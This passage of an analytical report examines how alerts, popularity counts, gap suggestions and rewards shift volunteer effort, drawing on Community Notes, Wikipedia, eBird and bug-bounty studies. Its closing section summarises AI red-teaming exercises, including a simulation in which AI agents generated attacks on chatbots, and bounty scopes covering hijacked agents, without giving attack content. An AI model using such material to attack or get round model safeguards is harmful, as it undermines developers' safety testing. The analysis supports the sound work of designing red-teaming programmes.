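The move towards politics is easier to interpret. Gong and Wu sorted the notes into seven categories and calculated each writer's shares with and without alerts. On average, politics and conflict rose from 40.6% of a writer's notes to 46.7%, while policy violations fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. Pooling all the notes, which gives prolific writers more weight, produces a larger difference for politics, from 38.3% to 46.6%. Health fell from 9.3% to 4.1%. (Coincidentally, 9.3% is also the proportion of health notes that writers produced under an alert. For politics it was 22.2%.)

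A lack of public interest does not obviously explain the fall in fact-checking on health, because health had a slightly larger share of requests than of notes in Pilarski and Pröllochs's data. Perhaps health requests were spread over many posts, few of which reached the threshold, or perhaps top writers saw the alerts and left them to somebody with medical knowledge. Lowering the threshold would help in the first case, but an organiser would need different volunteers in the second.

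### Why requested political posts still went without notes

Chuai and colleagues report two results about political posts that seem to contradict each other. Among posts with at least five requests, political posts had 0.714 times the odds of receiving a note that other posts had. (The odds are the number of posts that received a note divided by the number that did not.) Yet among posts on which top writers had written notes, the odds that the note came after the fifth request rather than before it were 1.287 times as high for political posts as for other posts. Both figures account for other characteristics of the post and its author.

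The first result covers all requested posts and all contributors, most of whom never see alerts. Going by the percentages in the paper, about 47% of the political posts received a note, compared with 58% of the others. Chuai and colleagues suggest that contributors prefer claims that are easier to check. The second result covers only posts with notes and compares which posts top writers chose before and after an alert could have appeared. If 30% of their earlier notes had been on political posts, an odds ratio of 1.287 would raise that share to about 36%. So top writers can write a larger share of their notes on political posts after an alert while more than half of the requested political posts still receive no note.

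The two studies that compared topics agree on politics but on little else. Chuai and colleagues found that science gained slightly under alerts and entertainment lost, whereas Gong and Wu found the opposite. The two studies used different categories, and Chuai and colleagues' results for science and entertainment did not hold up when they compared the same writers before and after the threshold. Their result for politics held up, although the odds ratio fell from 1.287 to 1.176.

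Chuai and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate how misleading each post was. Posts with the highest possible rating had 1.63 times the odds of receiving their top-writer note after the threshold, compared with posts rated not misleading at all. This suggests that top writers did not simply choose the most popular posts. There was no clear change in whether the posters leaned Republican or Democratic.

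### How much concentration increased

Gong and Wu published the number of notes in each category but did not calculate an effective number. The table includes one calculated from their counts. It also shows how many of every 100 submitted notes became public, based on the counts and their publication rates.

| Category | Share of notes, no alert | Share of notes, alert | Published per 100 notes, no alert | Published per 100 notes, alert |
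|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and conflict | 38.3% | 46.6% | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Policy violations | 25.0% | 21.7% | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Social and civil issues | 11.9% | 13.4% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Health | 9.3% | 4.1% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Science and technology | 7.6% | 5.3% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Entertainment | 4.7% | 5.6% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Business and finance | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Effective number of categories | 4.15 | 3.44 | 4.67 | 3.94 |

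The effective number is 4.15 for notes without alerts and 3.44 for notes with them. It is also lower with alerts when calculated from Shannon entropy (5.14 without, 4.56 with) and when the awkward category of policy violations is left out (3.15 without, 2.52 with).

Only 19% of the 318 writers' notes were alerted, so their overall output changed less than the drop to 3.44 suggests. The effective number for all 54,874 of their notes is 4.02. If their notes without alerts show what they would otherwise have written, alerts reduced the effective number by about 3%. The effect on Community Notes as a whole must have been smaller still, because alerted notes made up only about 2% of the total. Gong and Wu identified 14,827 alerted notes in all languages, while Pilarski and Pröllochs counted more than 670,000 notes over a similar period. With an uptake of 2% and the shares in the table, the mixture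 rule gives a fall from 4.15 to about 4.13.

The alerts look better when judged by published notes. In every category except health, 100 notes written with an alert yielded more published notes than 100 written without one. Science received a smaller share of the writing under alerts, but alerted science notes were so much more likely to be published that readers still saw more of them. Health received a smaller share of the writing and also had fewer notes published. An organiser who cares about what the public sees could reasonably regard the alerts as a success with one serious gap, even though they increased concentration.

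With or without alerts, readers also saw a more even mix of subjects than writers produced, because political notes often fail to win agreement between people with different views. ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most ratings and judged 11 accurate and necessary. Only two of those 11 had appeared on X.

### Publication gains and the pivot penalty

Gong and Wu counted a note as published if it had ever earned "helpful" status, even if it later lost that status. By this measure, 28.2% of alerted notes were published, compared with 16.3% of the others. Their model adjusted for differences in writers' skill and in how much disagreement topics cause. The estimated gain ranged from 8.4 percentage points for politics (from 10.8% to 19.2%) to 20.2 points for science and technology (from 14.0% to 34.3%).

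The adjustment makes a big difference in some categories. The publication rate for health notes was only 3 points higher with an alert than without, but the modelled gain is at least 8.4 points in every category. This may be because the health notes without alerts came disproportionately from writers who were good at getting notes published. The estimate for health is somewhat uncertain because only 426 health notes had alerts.

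Gong and Wu offer two explanations for the gains. Writers may take more care over a note when they know other people want it. Alternatively, the posts that attract requests may be more clearly misleading, which makes agreement easier to reach. They cannot separate the two with their data. Chuai and colleagues found that notes by top writers after the fifth request averaged a helpfulness score of 0.231, compared with 0.172 for other notes on requested posts. They attribute part of this advantage to the choice of more misleading posts.

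Visibility probably helps too, because notes on popular posts are more likely to get the ratings they need for publication. Miller and colleagues also report that top writers' notes get priority in the notifications that ask contributors for ratings. Writers can lose and regain top status. By definition, they held it whenever they wrote an alerted note, but Gong and Wu did not require this for notes in the comparison group. If the same priority applied in 2024 and 2025, some of the apparent effect of alerts may be due to status.

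The gain was smaller when the post was further from the writer's recent subjects. Gong and Wu call this a *pivot penalty*, a term from Hill and colleagues' research, which found that scientists' work tends to have less impact when they move into unfamiliar fields. For alerted notes, the publication rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in topic shift. An increase from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the rate by about 3.6 points, well below the gain associated with the alert. Alerted notes remained more likely to be published than the others across the whole range.

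Among notes written without alerts, the publication rate rose slightly with topic shift. Perhaps writers who choose a new subject themselves tend to pick one they can handle, while those who respond to alerts take on posts they should have left alone. If so, Gong and Wu are right to recommend sending alerts to writers who have worked on related subjects.

But the penalty may have more to do with politics than with unfamiliarity. The penalty calculation, unlike the main model, does not adjust for the note's subject. If a writer who usually covers scams follows an alert to a political post, the note will have a high topic shift, but the writer will also have moved from a category in which 36% of alerted notes were published to one in which 23% were. Enough moves like this would produce a pivot penalty even if every writer were equally competent on every subject. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar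 writers within each category would show how much of the penalty remains.

### How much of the shift did alerts cause?

Alerts appear on posts that many people have asked about, and those posts are popular and often political. Even if top writers ignored every alert and just wrote about popular posts, their notes on alerted posts would still be more political than their other notes. Gong and Wu compared each writer's notes on alerted posts with the same writer's other notes, which removes differences between writers but not differences between posts.

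The before-and-after comparison by Chuai and colleagues has a similar weakness. They argue that if alerts had no influence, the posts that top writers covered before and after the fifth request should look alike. That holds only if requests arrive equally fast on every subject. If an angry political post collects five requests in an hour while a misleading film trailer takes a day, most of the notes on the political post will come after the fifth request and most of those on the trailer before it. Political posts would then make up a larger share of those covered after the fifth request, even if nobody looked at the alerts.

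Notes by contributors who cannot see alerts would provide a good check. If those notes also become more political after the fifth request, alerts cannot be the main reason. None of the three studies reports this comparison, although X's public data should make it possible. An experiment would be better. When X launched the feature, according to its pilot-era guide, half of contributors could both request and write notes while the other half could only write them, so that X could see whether having both abilities was useful. X does not appear to have published a similar test of showing contributors the alerts.

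Combining two of the studies gives a rough idea of how much selection could matter. Suppose the 32% increase found by Pilarski and Pröllochs meant 32% more notes and applied to Gong and Wu's writers. Then of every 132 alerted notes, 100 would have appeared anyway, and alerts would have prompted only the other 32, or about a quarter. Removing that quarter evenly from all seven categories gives an effective number of 4.05 without alerts, compared with the actual 4.02. Most of the difference between 4.15 and 4.02 would then come from popular posts that the writers would have covered anyway. The true effect would be larger if the prompted notes were more political than other alerted notes, which is possible, but nobody has measured this.

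It is also unclear whether the alerts drew notes away from other posts, a question Pilarski and Pröllochs leave open. The answer determines whether health gained or lost notes. Health lost about 550 notes if all 10,432 alerted notes replaced notes with the usual mix of subjects, and gained 426 if all of them were additional. It lost notes overall only if more than 44% of the alerted notes replaced others. Comparing each top writer's total output before and after busy periods for alerts would be a start, though big news events would affect both alerts and output.

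Gong and Wu's categories are also uncertain because they come from the text of the notes, not the posts. A note that says only that a video is an AI-generated scam counts as a policy violation, even if the video shows a president. Posts with many requests may also attract more notes, which would give the sorting method more text and a better chance of detecting that a post was political. This could explain some of the apparent move from policy violations to politics. Chuai and colleagues used X's labels for the posts and still found a move towards politics, so the wording of notes is unlikely to explain all of it.

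No replication of these results appears to have been published by December 2026, and repeating the studies on current data would not be straightforward. X has changed the threshold, and AI writers now respond to the same requests as people. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* explains that, since February 2026, a top writer can also trigger an AI draft by flagging a post. Top writers can therefore respond to an alert without writing a note, so a new study would have to count flags as well as notes.

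## When cues concentrate volunteer effort and when they spread it

The Community Notes studies could not fully separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the post that carried it. Researchers in other fields have often avoided this problem by randomising who saw a cue or which targets received one. Their participants were choosing songs, signing petitions, writing encyclopaedia articles or classifying photographs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to AI testing, though the directions might. Cues based on popularity concentrated effort, sometimes only slightly. Cues that pointed to gaps drew volunteers to neglected targets, and worked better when the targets matched the volunteers' interests.

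### Download counts in a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to see either only the names of the bands and songs, or also how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. They divided the visitors who saw download counts among eight separate copies of the market, called worlds, and each visitor saw only the counts from their own world. Every song started with no downloads.

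The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download count was the only cue. Inequality between songs, measured with the Gini coefficient, was higher in all eight worlds with counts than among visitors who chose without them. The second time, visitors who saw counts also saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. All eight worlds were again more unequal, this time by a wider margin. The wider margin may be due as much to position as to popularity, because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list. No group saw a ranked list without counts, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

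Counts also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could rank almost anywhere, depending on its world. An organiser who runs one red-teaming programme sees only one of the possible outcomes. If malware tops a public list of the most-tested risks, the organiser cannot tell from the list whether volunteers thought it especially important or a few early testers happened to start there.

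### Early success and cumulative advantage

Sociologists call it *cumulative advantage* when early success makes later success more likely. A simple model starts with an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

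In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues published a test of this idea in which they gave out successes at random on four real websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, 70% of projects that received a donation from the researchers attracted further donations, compared with 39% of the others, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). The State University of New York reports smaller differences on the other three sites. Readers rated 90% of endorsed product reviews "very helpful", against 77% of the others. Among top Wikipedia editors, 40% of those who received an award from the researchers received another within five months, against 31% of the rest. On the petition site Change.org, 66% of petitions that started with a dozen extra signatures attracted at least one more, against 52% of the others.

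Stony Brook University, where van de Rijt worked, reported that larger gifts did not lead to greater later success. An organiser who wants to help a neglected category might therefore get most of the benefit from the first visible contribution.

Petitions with a head start went on to collect an average of 2.32 signatures and the others 1.74, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tested the effect again by posting 400 petitions about economic inequality and giving each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at launch. When the researchers excluded people who signed more than one petition, the four groups gained an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 further signatures. The trend was statistically significant but tiny, with about 150 initial signatures producing one extra. When they included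 the repeat signers, one of whom signed 321 of the 400 petitions, the trend was no longer significant.

A petition that started with 59 signatures was no easier to find than one with 5, because none of the starting numbers was high enough to put a petition on Change.org's list of popular petitions. This difference from the music market may explain why the effect was so small. Counts probably matter more when a website also uses them to decide what people see, but they can have some effect alone, as the randomly ordered grid of songs showed.

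An early advantage can last without growing in relative terms. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the arbitrary successes in the four 2014 experiments multiplied later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable. The paper cites a similar pattern in a European grant competition, where applicants who just qualified for funding later won money at about twice the rate of those who just missed it. If luck doubled the rate at which one of two otherwise equal risk categories received reports, that category's share of new reports would rise to two-thirds and stay there.

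### Choosing the kind of feedback

An organiser who updates a cue from new results can choose whether it reinforces early leads or corrects them. Suppose volunteers choose between testing a chatbot for cyberattacks and testing its medical advice. A quarter of all reports follow the cue, and the organiser updates it after every report. The table shows the long-run share of reports about cyberattacks under three rules for updating the cue. The results for the first rule come from the model by Fleder and Hosanagar described earlier, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

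| What the cue recommends | If 60% would choose cyberattacks unprompted | If 90% would |
|---|---|---|
| The category with the most reports | 70% or 45%, depending on which leads early | 93% |
| Either category, with a probability equal to its share so far | 60% | 90% |
| The category with the fewest reports | 50% | 68% |

Recommending categories in proportion to their share of existing reports doesn't change the eventual split, although early chance imbalances take longer to fade. Recommending the category with the fewest reports is self-correcting, because the cue switches as soon as that category catches up. But the cue only redirects volunteers who follow it, so if 90% of volunteers prefer cyberattacks and the cue determines only a quarter of the reports, the two categories will not become equal. An organiser who wants unequal shares can recommend whichever category is furthest below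 its target.

### Recommending missing Wikipedia articles

Wulczyn, West and colleagues (2016) ran a large randomised test of a gap cue on Wikipedia, reported in *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation*. They found articles that existed in English but not in French, predicted how many readers each would attract in French, and divided the top 300,000 at random into three equal groups. In June 2015 they emailed 12,040 editors who seemed to know both languages and suggested five articles to each. Half of the editors, chosen at random, received articles from the first group that resembled their previous work. The other half received randomly chosen articles from the second group. The researchers recommended no articles from the third group.

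Within a month, volunteers had created 1.05% of the matched suggestions, 0.59% of the random ones and 0.32% of the articles in the group without recommendations. The emails thus led volunteers to create roughly 300 more of the suggested articles. Most people ignored the emails, and only 2.3% of the editors who received matched suggestions published one, compared with 1.1% of those who received random suggestions. Of all the editors with matched suggestions, 4.3% at least started an article, compared with 7.0% of those who had edited in the previous month.

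The extra articles do not seem to have been worse than others. Wikipedia deleted 6.1% of them within three months, compared with 27.5% of all new French articles. Many new articles are spam, so this comparison makes the prompted articles look better than they should, but they also scored about as highly on an automatic quality measure as unprompted articles of similar importance.

Some of the effort may have come at the expense of other articles. In the month before the emails, volunteers created 0.36% of the 300,000 missing articles. Afterwards, the rate in the group without recommendations was 0.32%. Wulczyn and colleagues conclude from this small drop that their comparison was sound, which is reasonable. But the drop would apply to about 240,000 articles that were not recommended, while the gain applied to about 60,000. If the emails caused the whole drop, they produced about 280 articles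 and prevented about 90, a third as many. Chance or the start of the summer could also explain a drop of this size. These rates cover only the creation of missing articles, so they would not show effort taken from other work, such as improving existing articles.

Wulczyn and colleagues suggested each article to at most one editor. This kept editors from converging on the same gap, as they could if everyone saw the same list. A red-teaming dashboard could likewise show different testers different neglected categories. The researchers also ranked missing articles by expected readership, which kept editors from spending time on articles nobody would read but favoured subjects that were already popular. One editor objected to translating English articles into French, calling it "language imperialism". Any list of gaps reflects somebody's view of what a complete collection would contain, and this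 one used English Wikipedia as the standard.

Filling gaps between languages does not necessarily make an encyclopaedia more balanced between subjects, and the researchers did not measure that balance. An editor who writes about battles would tend to receive suggestions about other battles. If suggestions match volunteers' existing interests exactly, the mix of subjects stays the same while the number of missing articles falls.

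The mixture rule can be used to weigh this drawback against the higher uptake. In the earlier example of 100 red-team reports, the gap cue with an uptake of 0.1 would raise the effective number of categories from 2.74 to 3.03. Matching suggestions to volunteers' experience might double the uptake to 0.2, but those who responded might move only half as far from the usual mix. The two changes would then cancel out, leaving the effective number at 3.03. If matching moved them less than half as far, random suggestions would spread effort more widely despite attracting fewer people.

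### Rewarding birdwatchers for going elsewhere

Volunteers on eBird, a programme that collects bird sightings for research and conservation, submit most of their observations from places near where people live. *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, by Xue, Davies and colleagues, describes a game meant to change this, called Avicaching, which began in two New York counties in March 2015. Birdwatchers earned points for each checklist they submitted from public places with no previous eBird observations. The points counted in a lottery for prizes such as binoculars. The organisers adjusted the points every week.

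Between mid-June and mid-September, 19.1% of the observations in the two counties (482 of 2,522) came from these places. Cortland, the less-visited county, had 202 observations, compared with 87 in the same months of the previous two years combined. The researchers' score for unevenness fell from 0.017 to 0.013. If they calculated it from the shares of the 116 locations in their data, it equals the concentration minus 1/116, and the effective number of locations rose from about 39 to about 46.

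Xue and colleagues compared the game with earlier years rather than with similar counties without it, so eBird's general growth may account for part of the increase, though probably not for most of the visits to places that had never had any. They describe the 19.1% as effort that "shifted" from well-covered places, but some of those trips may have been additional. The design also cannot separate the effects of the points, the prizes, and simply publishing a list of neglected places.

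The new observations seem to have improved predictions of where birds live in Cortland. When the researchers added them to a model, its prediction error (log loss) fell from 0.44 to 0.30 for the ovenbird and from 0.51 to 0.38 for the wood thrush, both of which live in forests. It fell only from 0.47 to 0.46 for the house finch, which is common around homes. This fits the game's emphasis on forest and farmland, which volunteers had neglected. Part of the improvement may reflect the larger number of observations, because the comparison model left out the new ones without replacing them.

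To set the points, the researchers estimated what share of the effort at each location would move to each of the others. Their model used the points on offer, the distance and features such as the number of species a visitor could expect to see. Its error in predicting where people went was 0.26, compared with 0.36 for a forecast that assumed they would repeat their past habits. A model like this can estimate which targets lose effort, whereas the mixture rule has to assume it. But the model needs a record of what volunteers did before rewards were introduced, which a new programme will not have.

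### Whether one contribution attracts others

Gap cues would take less effort to run if the first contribution to a neglected target attracted others. *Content Growth and Attention Contagion in Information Networks* (Zhu, Walker and Muchnik, 2020) looked for this effect in Wikipedia articles that students in the United States and Canada had expanded as coursework. A version of the research in Zhu (2021), *Bias, inequality, and polarization in modern digital information systems*, gives the details. The researchers paired 2,766 of these articles with others of similar age, length and popularity. Over the six months after the coursework, the expanded articles gained about 12% in page views relative to their pairs, along with 3.6 more edits and two more editors each. The increase in views was larger for articles that had been less popular.

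Some of this attention spread through links that students added. The newly linked articles gained about 13%, and as much as 22% if the link led from a popular article to an unpopular one. The researchers detected little or no gain for articles that the expanded ones already linked to.

These findings suggest working on neglected articles in linked groups. Suppose three articles all link to one another, each receives 100 visits from outside, and 10% of readers follow each link. Their first clicks produce 60 extra views, and clicks from there to the third article add another 6. Zhu and colleagues used real traffic data to simulate a 10% increase in outside visits to either a linked group or a scattered set of similar articles. The targeted articles' total gain was 106% greater for fully linked groups than for scattered articles, and 44% greater for looser groups. The researchers call these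 upper bounds, because editors may already work on related articles together. Scattering the visits also brought extra attention to more articles, so concentrating on one neglected group can leave other gaps unfilled.

Extra views and edits do not necessarily produce much new material. *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers added content to randomly chosen Wikipedia pages and tracked their growth. The pages gained more edits and new editors during the first two years, but these editors mostly modified the researchers' text and added little of their own. The effect on long-run growth was negligible. Both sets of results could be right if new content mainly attracts people who correct it. Where they disagree, the randomised experiment deserves more weight, because students or their teachers may have picked subjects that were already about to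 become popular.

The Wikipedia experiment also makes the Kickstarter result less encouraging. A developer might publish one good example of a chatbot giving a wrong drug dose, hoping that other red-teamers will look for similar errors. But the red-teamers might only discuss and refine that example, and then the developer would still have to keep asking people to test medical advice.

### Prompts that change how people work

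Some prompts affect what volunteers do with a target rather than which one they choose. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, tested two messages in a Reddit news forum with more than 14 million subscribers. The experiment covered 1,104 discussions of articles from outlets that readers often reported as inaccurate. Software randomly assigned each discussion no message, a message encouraging readers to post links to further evidence, or that message plus a suggestion to consider downvoting the article. Both messages made comments more likely to contain a link.

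Matias estimates that the message about evidence could lead to 27 more comments with links each day, out of the 494 that readers posted on such articles. This assumes the number of comments stays the same, but discussions with this message averaged 12 comments, compared with 61 in discussions without one. If more than about 1.3% of comments would have contained links anyway, the average discussion with the message had fewer comments with links, even though a larger share of its comments had them. An organiser who reports only the share of volunteers who follow a prompt could miss such a loss.

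The message may also have changed what later readers saw. Matias had expected more comments to push the articles up Reddit's rankings, but the planned analysis found no clear effect in either direction. An exploratory analysis that allowed for articles competing in the same ranking found that the message about evidence lowered an article by as many as 25 places out of 300. That would take it off the front page and might explain why it attracted fewer comments. The result needs confirmation because the analysis was exploratory, but if it holds, prompting people to check a target can also reduce the attention the target later receives.

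Information about a task can make volunteers more accurate but less productive. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, invited 3,300 members of Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists classify images, to identify features in photographs of African rangeland. A third received a plain invitation. Another third also learned that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning. The rest learned that it would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. Only 197 people took part.

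Volunteers with the plain invitation classified 35% of images completely correctly. The figure was 49% for those told about the scientific purpose and 45% for those told about the labour saved, although the second improvement could be due to chance. Volunteers with the plain invitation classified more images than either of these groups, and more than twice as many as the group told about the labour saved. After weighting for accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found no clear difference in the amount of useful work. They could not tell whether the messages changed how people worked or which people chose to take part. Fewer, better reports would suit a red-teaming programme that has too few reviewers, but they could leave a small category below its minimum.

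Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, asked people online to judge whether news was true. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy did not make them more likely to use a fact-checking service. People used the service less when they already knew about the story or thought it was easy to judge. The researchers chose the stories, so the experiment does not show whether money would draw volunteers to unfamiliar subjects.

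### Five predictions for AI programmes

In these experiments, five conditions seem to affect whether a cue concentrates effort or spreads it: where its content comes from, whether results feed back into it, how well the tasks fit the volunteers, whether rewards make up for unfamiliar work, and whether the cue adds effort. Each gives a prediction that a red-teaming or incident-reporting programme could test.

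Showing volunteers a list of the most-tested risks should reduce the effective number of categories, while showing them the categories furthest below target should bring actual shares closer to their targets. The evidence that popularity cues concentrate choices is strong, because they did so in all 16 music worlds that showed counts, although the effect was very small in the petition experiment. The evidence for gap cues is moderate, because the Wikipedia experiment was randomised but did not measure overall balance, and the eBird researchers measured balance without randomising.

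Showing red-teamers a list of popular targets should affect which risks become popular, as well as how popular they become. If two groups each see a continually updated list of their own favourite targets, their favourites should differ more than those of two groups who see no list. Salganik and colleagues provide strong evidence of this effect for songs, but not for checking. A regularly updated list of gaps in testing should instead make the groups' choices more similar, because both groups will cover the risks more evenly if enough volunteers respond. eBird's weekly changes to its rewards are consistent with this, but Xue and colleagues did not compare them with fixed rewards.

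Suggestions that match volunteers' previous work should get about twice the response of random ones. For example, a nurse who has reported a chatbot's mistakes about insulin should be more willing to test its advice about other medicines than its advice about tax. The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from a single month on French Wikipedia. The pivot penalty on Community Notes suggests that familiar work may also be more successful, although the move towards politics could explain that result. The emptiest categories may have no suitable volunteers, so the organiser would need to recruit some.

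Rewards should make volunteers more willing to take on unfamiliar work. An incident programme should receive more reports about neglected kinds of system if it offers points for the first such reports than if it only lists those systems. The evidence is weak because Avicaching introduced its list, points and prizes together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the list. Bodishtianu and colleagues' result also casts doubt on this prediction, though their bonus rewarded accuracy rather than switching subjects. Bug bounties are a closer comparison for AI developers.

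Finally, a gap cue should add more reports to neglected categories than it takes from the others. Going by the French Wikipedia figures, a cue that brings in 30 more reports about faulty benefits systems might reduce reports on other subjects by about 10. This is the least certain of the five predictions, because the estimate of displacement is based on a small drop that may have been due to chance. It is more likely to hold for incident reporting, where people can give an extra evening, than for a two-week red-teaming exercise where volunteers have already committed all the time they can spare.

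## Directing external red-teamers

Developers give outside red-teamers anything from an open invitation to instructions that fix nearly every feature of the target. Tighter control makes it easier to predict where the effort will go, but it has not always spread the effort more widely, and it makes the organiser responsible for whatever the list of targets leaves out. The evidence is weaker than in the song and Wikipedia experiments because the studies of human red-teamers compare exercises that differed in many ways at once, and the largest study of instructions used AI agents instead of people.

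### Open invitations and suggested topics

The AI developer Anthropic gave its testers a lot of freedom in an early exercise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses from chatbots. The instructions asked them to "make the AI behave badly", to be creative and to keep to one topic per conversation. Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate, but it did not define harm.

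Reviewers later labelled a random sample of 1,000 attempts, about 3% of the total, assigning each up to two of 20 topics. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. The label "other" was also common, so even a list of 20 topics left out a good deal of what people tried.

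Research on volunteers predicts roughly this result. When nothing directs people elsewhere, they test what they already know, and anyone who uses the internet can recognize an insult. The example topics may also have contributed, but Anthropic did not compare different lists, so their effect is unknown.

Pay may have further narrowed the range of attempts. Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some raised their output by sending slight variations of one request. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, a concentration equivalent to having at most 77 equally active people. In a team like that, the mix of subjects depends on the habits of a few dozen workers, and adding occasional testers would barely change it.

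Ganguli and colleagues say they could have mentioned code in the instructions but preferred to be less prescriptive, to encourage creativity. They say they do not know how prescriptive instructions should be. Anthropic's own staff had found successful kinds of attack that are absent from the crowdworkers' data, so creativity alone did not fill the gaps. Adding a line about code would have been an easy way to direct crowdworkers to a gap. Few Wikipedia editors followed the suggestions they received by email, but those editors had not agreed to do anything. People reading the instructions for a paid task might respond more readily.

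*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* lists the crowdworkers' attempts as one of four widely used collections of test data, and anyone who reuses the collection inherits the gaps left by the crowdworkers' choices. The paper also argues that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused a public controversy. An organiser who suggests topics from recent headlines is therefore likely to reinforce this tendency.

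### What the wording of instructions can change

Few red-teaming exercises are now completely open-ended. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They sorted 26 of the human exercises by scope; 21 named specific categories of harm and five were open-ended. The instructions also varied in length and in whether they gave examples or defined harm.

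Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much such differences matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each one to name one of three kinds of harm (psychological, physical, or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI agent wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five AI models, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged which attempts had succeeded, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

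About 17% of the attacks succeeded. Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the model under attack shifts them by about 1.31. Increases of that size would raise the success rate to about 20.5% and 21.4%, respectively. Both factors are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models.

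The simulation measured how often AI agents succeeded at an assigned task. It did not measure how people divide their effort among kinds of harm, because each agent received one kind and could not choose another. The factor of 1.24 may also have little to do with framing, since models may have stronger safeguards against some harms than others. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that finding few harms of one kind reflects the instructions as well as the model. This advice is sensible, but it would hold even if the factor had been 1.

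The results are more useful for showing why organisers should judge coverage by counting attempts rather than successes. Averaged over the three levels of detail, about 20% of attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded, compared with 18% for autonomy and 13% for physical harm. If testers made the same number of attempts at each, the successes would split roughly 39%, 35% and 26%, and an organiser who counted only successes might wrongly conclude that testers had neglected physical harm.

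Instructions that contained examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. All versions of the same original shared these features, so other differences among the five originals could explain either result. Human testers might also react to an example in a way the simulated agents could not, by spending more time on its subject and less on everything else. An organiser who wants to include examples could give different ones to different testers, much as the Wikipedia researchers never suggested the same article twice.

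### Scopes and price lists

A bounty programme publishes a *scope*, the kinds of flaw it will pay for, and usually a table of prices. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three areas: AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions themselves, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. The scope excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that only make a chatbot speak rudely or reveal facts that a search engine would find.

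A nurse who discovered that ChatGPT gave the wrong doses for children would find no category for this on the list. OpenAI says it may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix, so the nurse could still report the problem but would have to argue for an exception. Researchers who report a hijacked agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it discourages people from looking for failures that are rare and severe.

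OpenAI's announcement gives no breakdown of the reports received, so the best evidence about how reward sizes affect coverage comes from Google's older bounty for ordinary security flaws. In July 2024, Google tripled the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after, using 957 flaws found by 487 researchers.

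After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, outsiders found three more top-tier flaws a month. Flaws from reports that Google's reviewers rated exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant change. Wang and colleagues know of no major reward changes at rival programmes during the period, and AI tools for finding flaws did not become common until 2025. Google had already published the same kind of table before July 2024, so the increase probably reflects the higher pay, or the publicity it attracted, more than the mention of a category.

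The extra top-tier flaws did not clearly come at the expense of others. The total rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, although Wang and colleagues' tests do not firmly establish that the rewards caused this wider rise. The share of flaws in Tier 2, a middle category, fell significantly, which they interpret as possible substitution. But with the total up 37%, that share could fall by just over a quarter without any drop in the number of Tier 2 flaws found. The counts also leave out unsuccessful searches, so researchers may have shifted more effort to top-tier systems than the counts suggest.

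Established researchers accounted for much of the increase in top-tier flaws. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to prices, while people who find a flaw by chance when using a product need only enough money to make a report worthwhile. A price list can therefore redirect the professionals, but a developer that wants to hear from the nurse would do better to accept a wide range of reports and make reporting easy.

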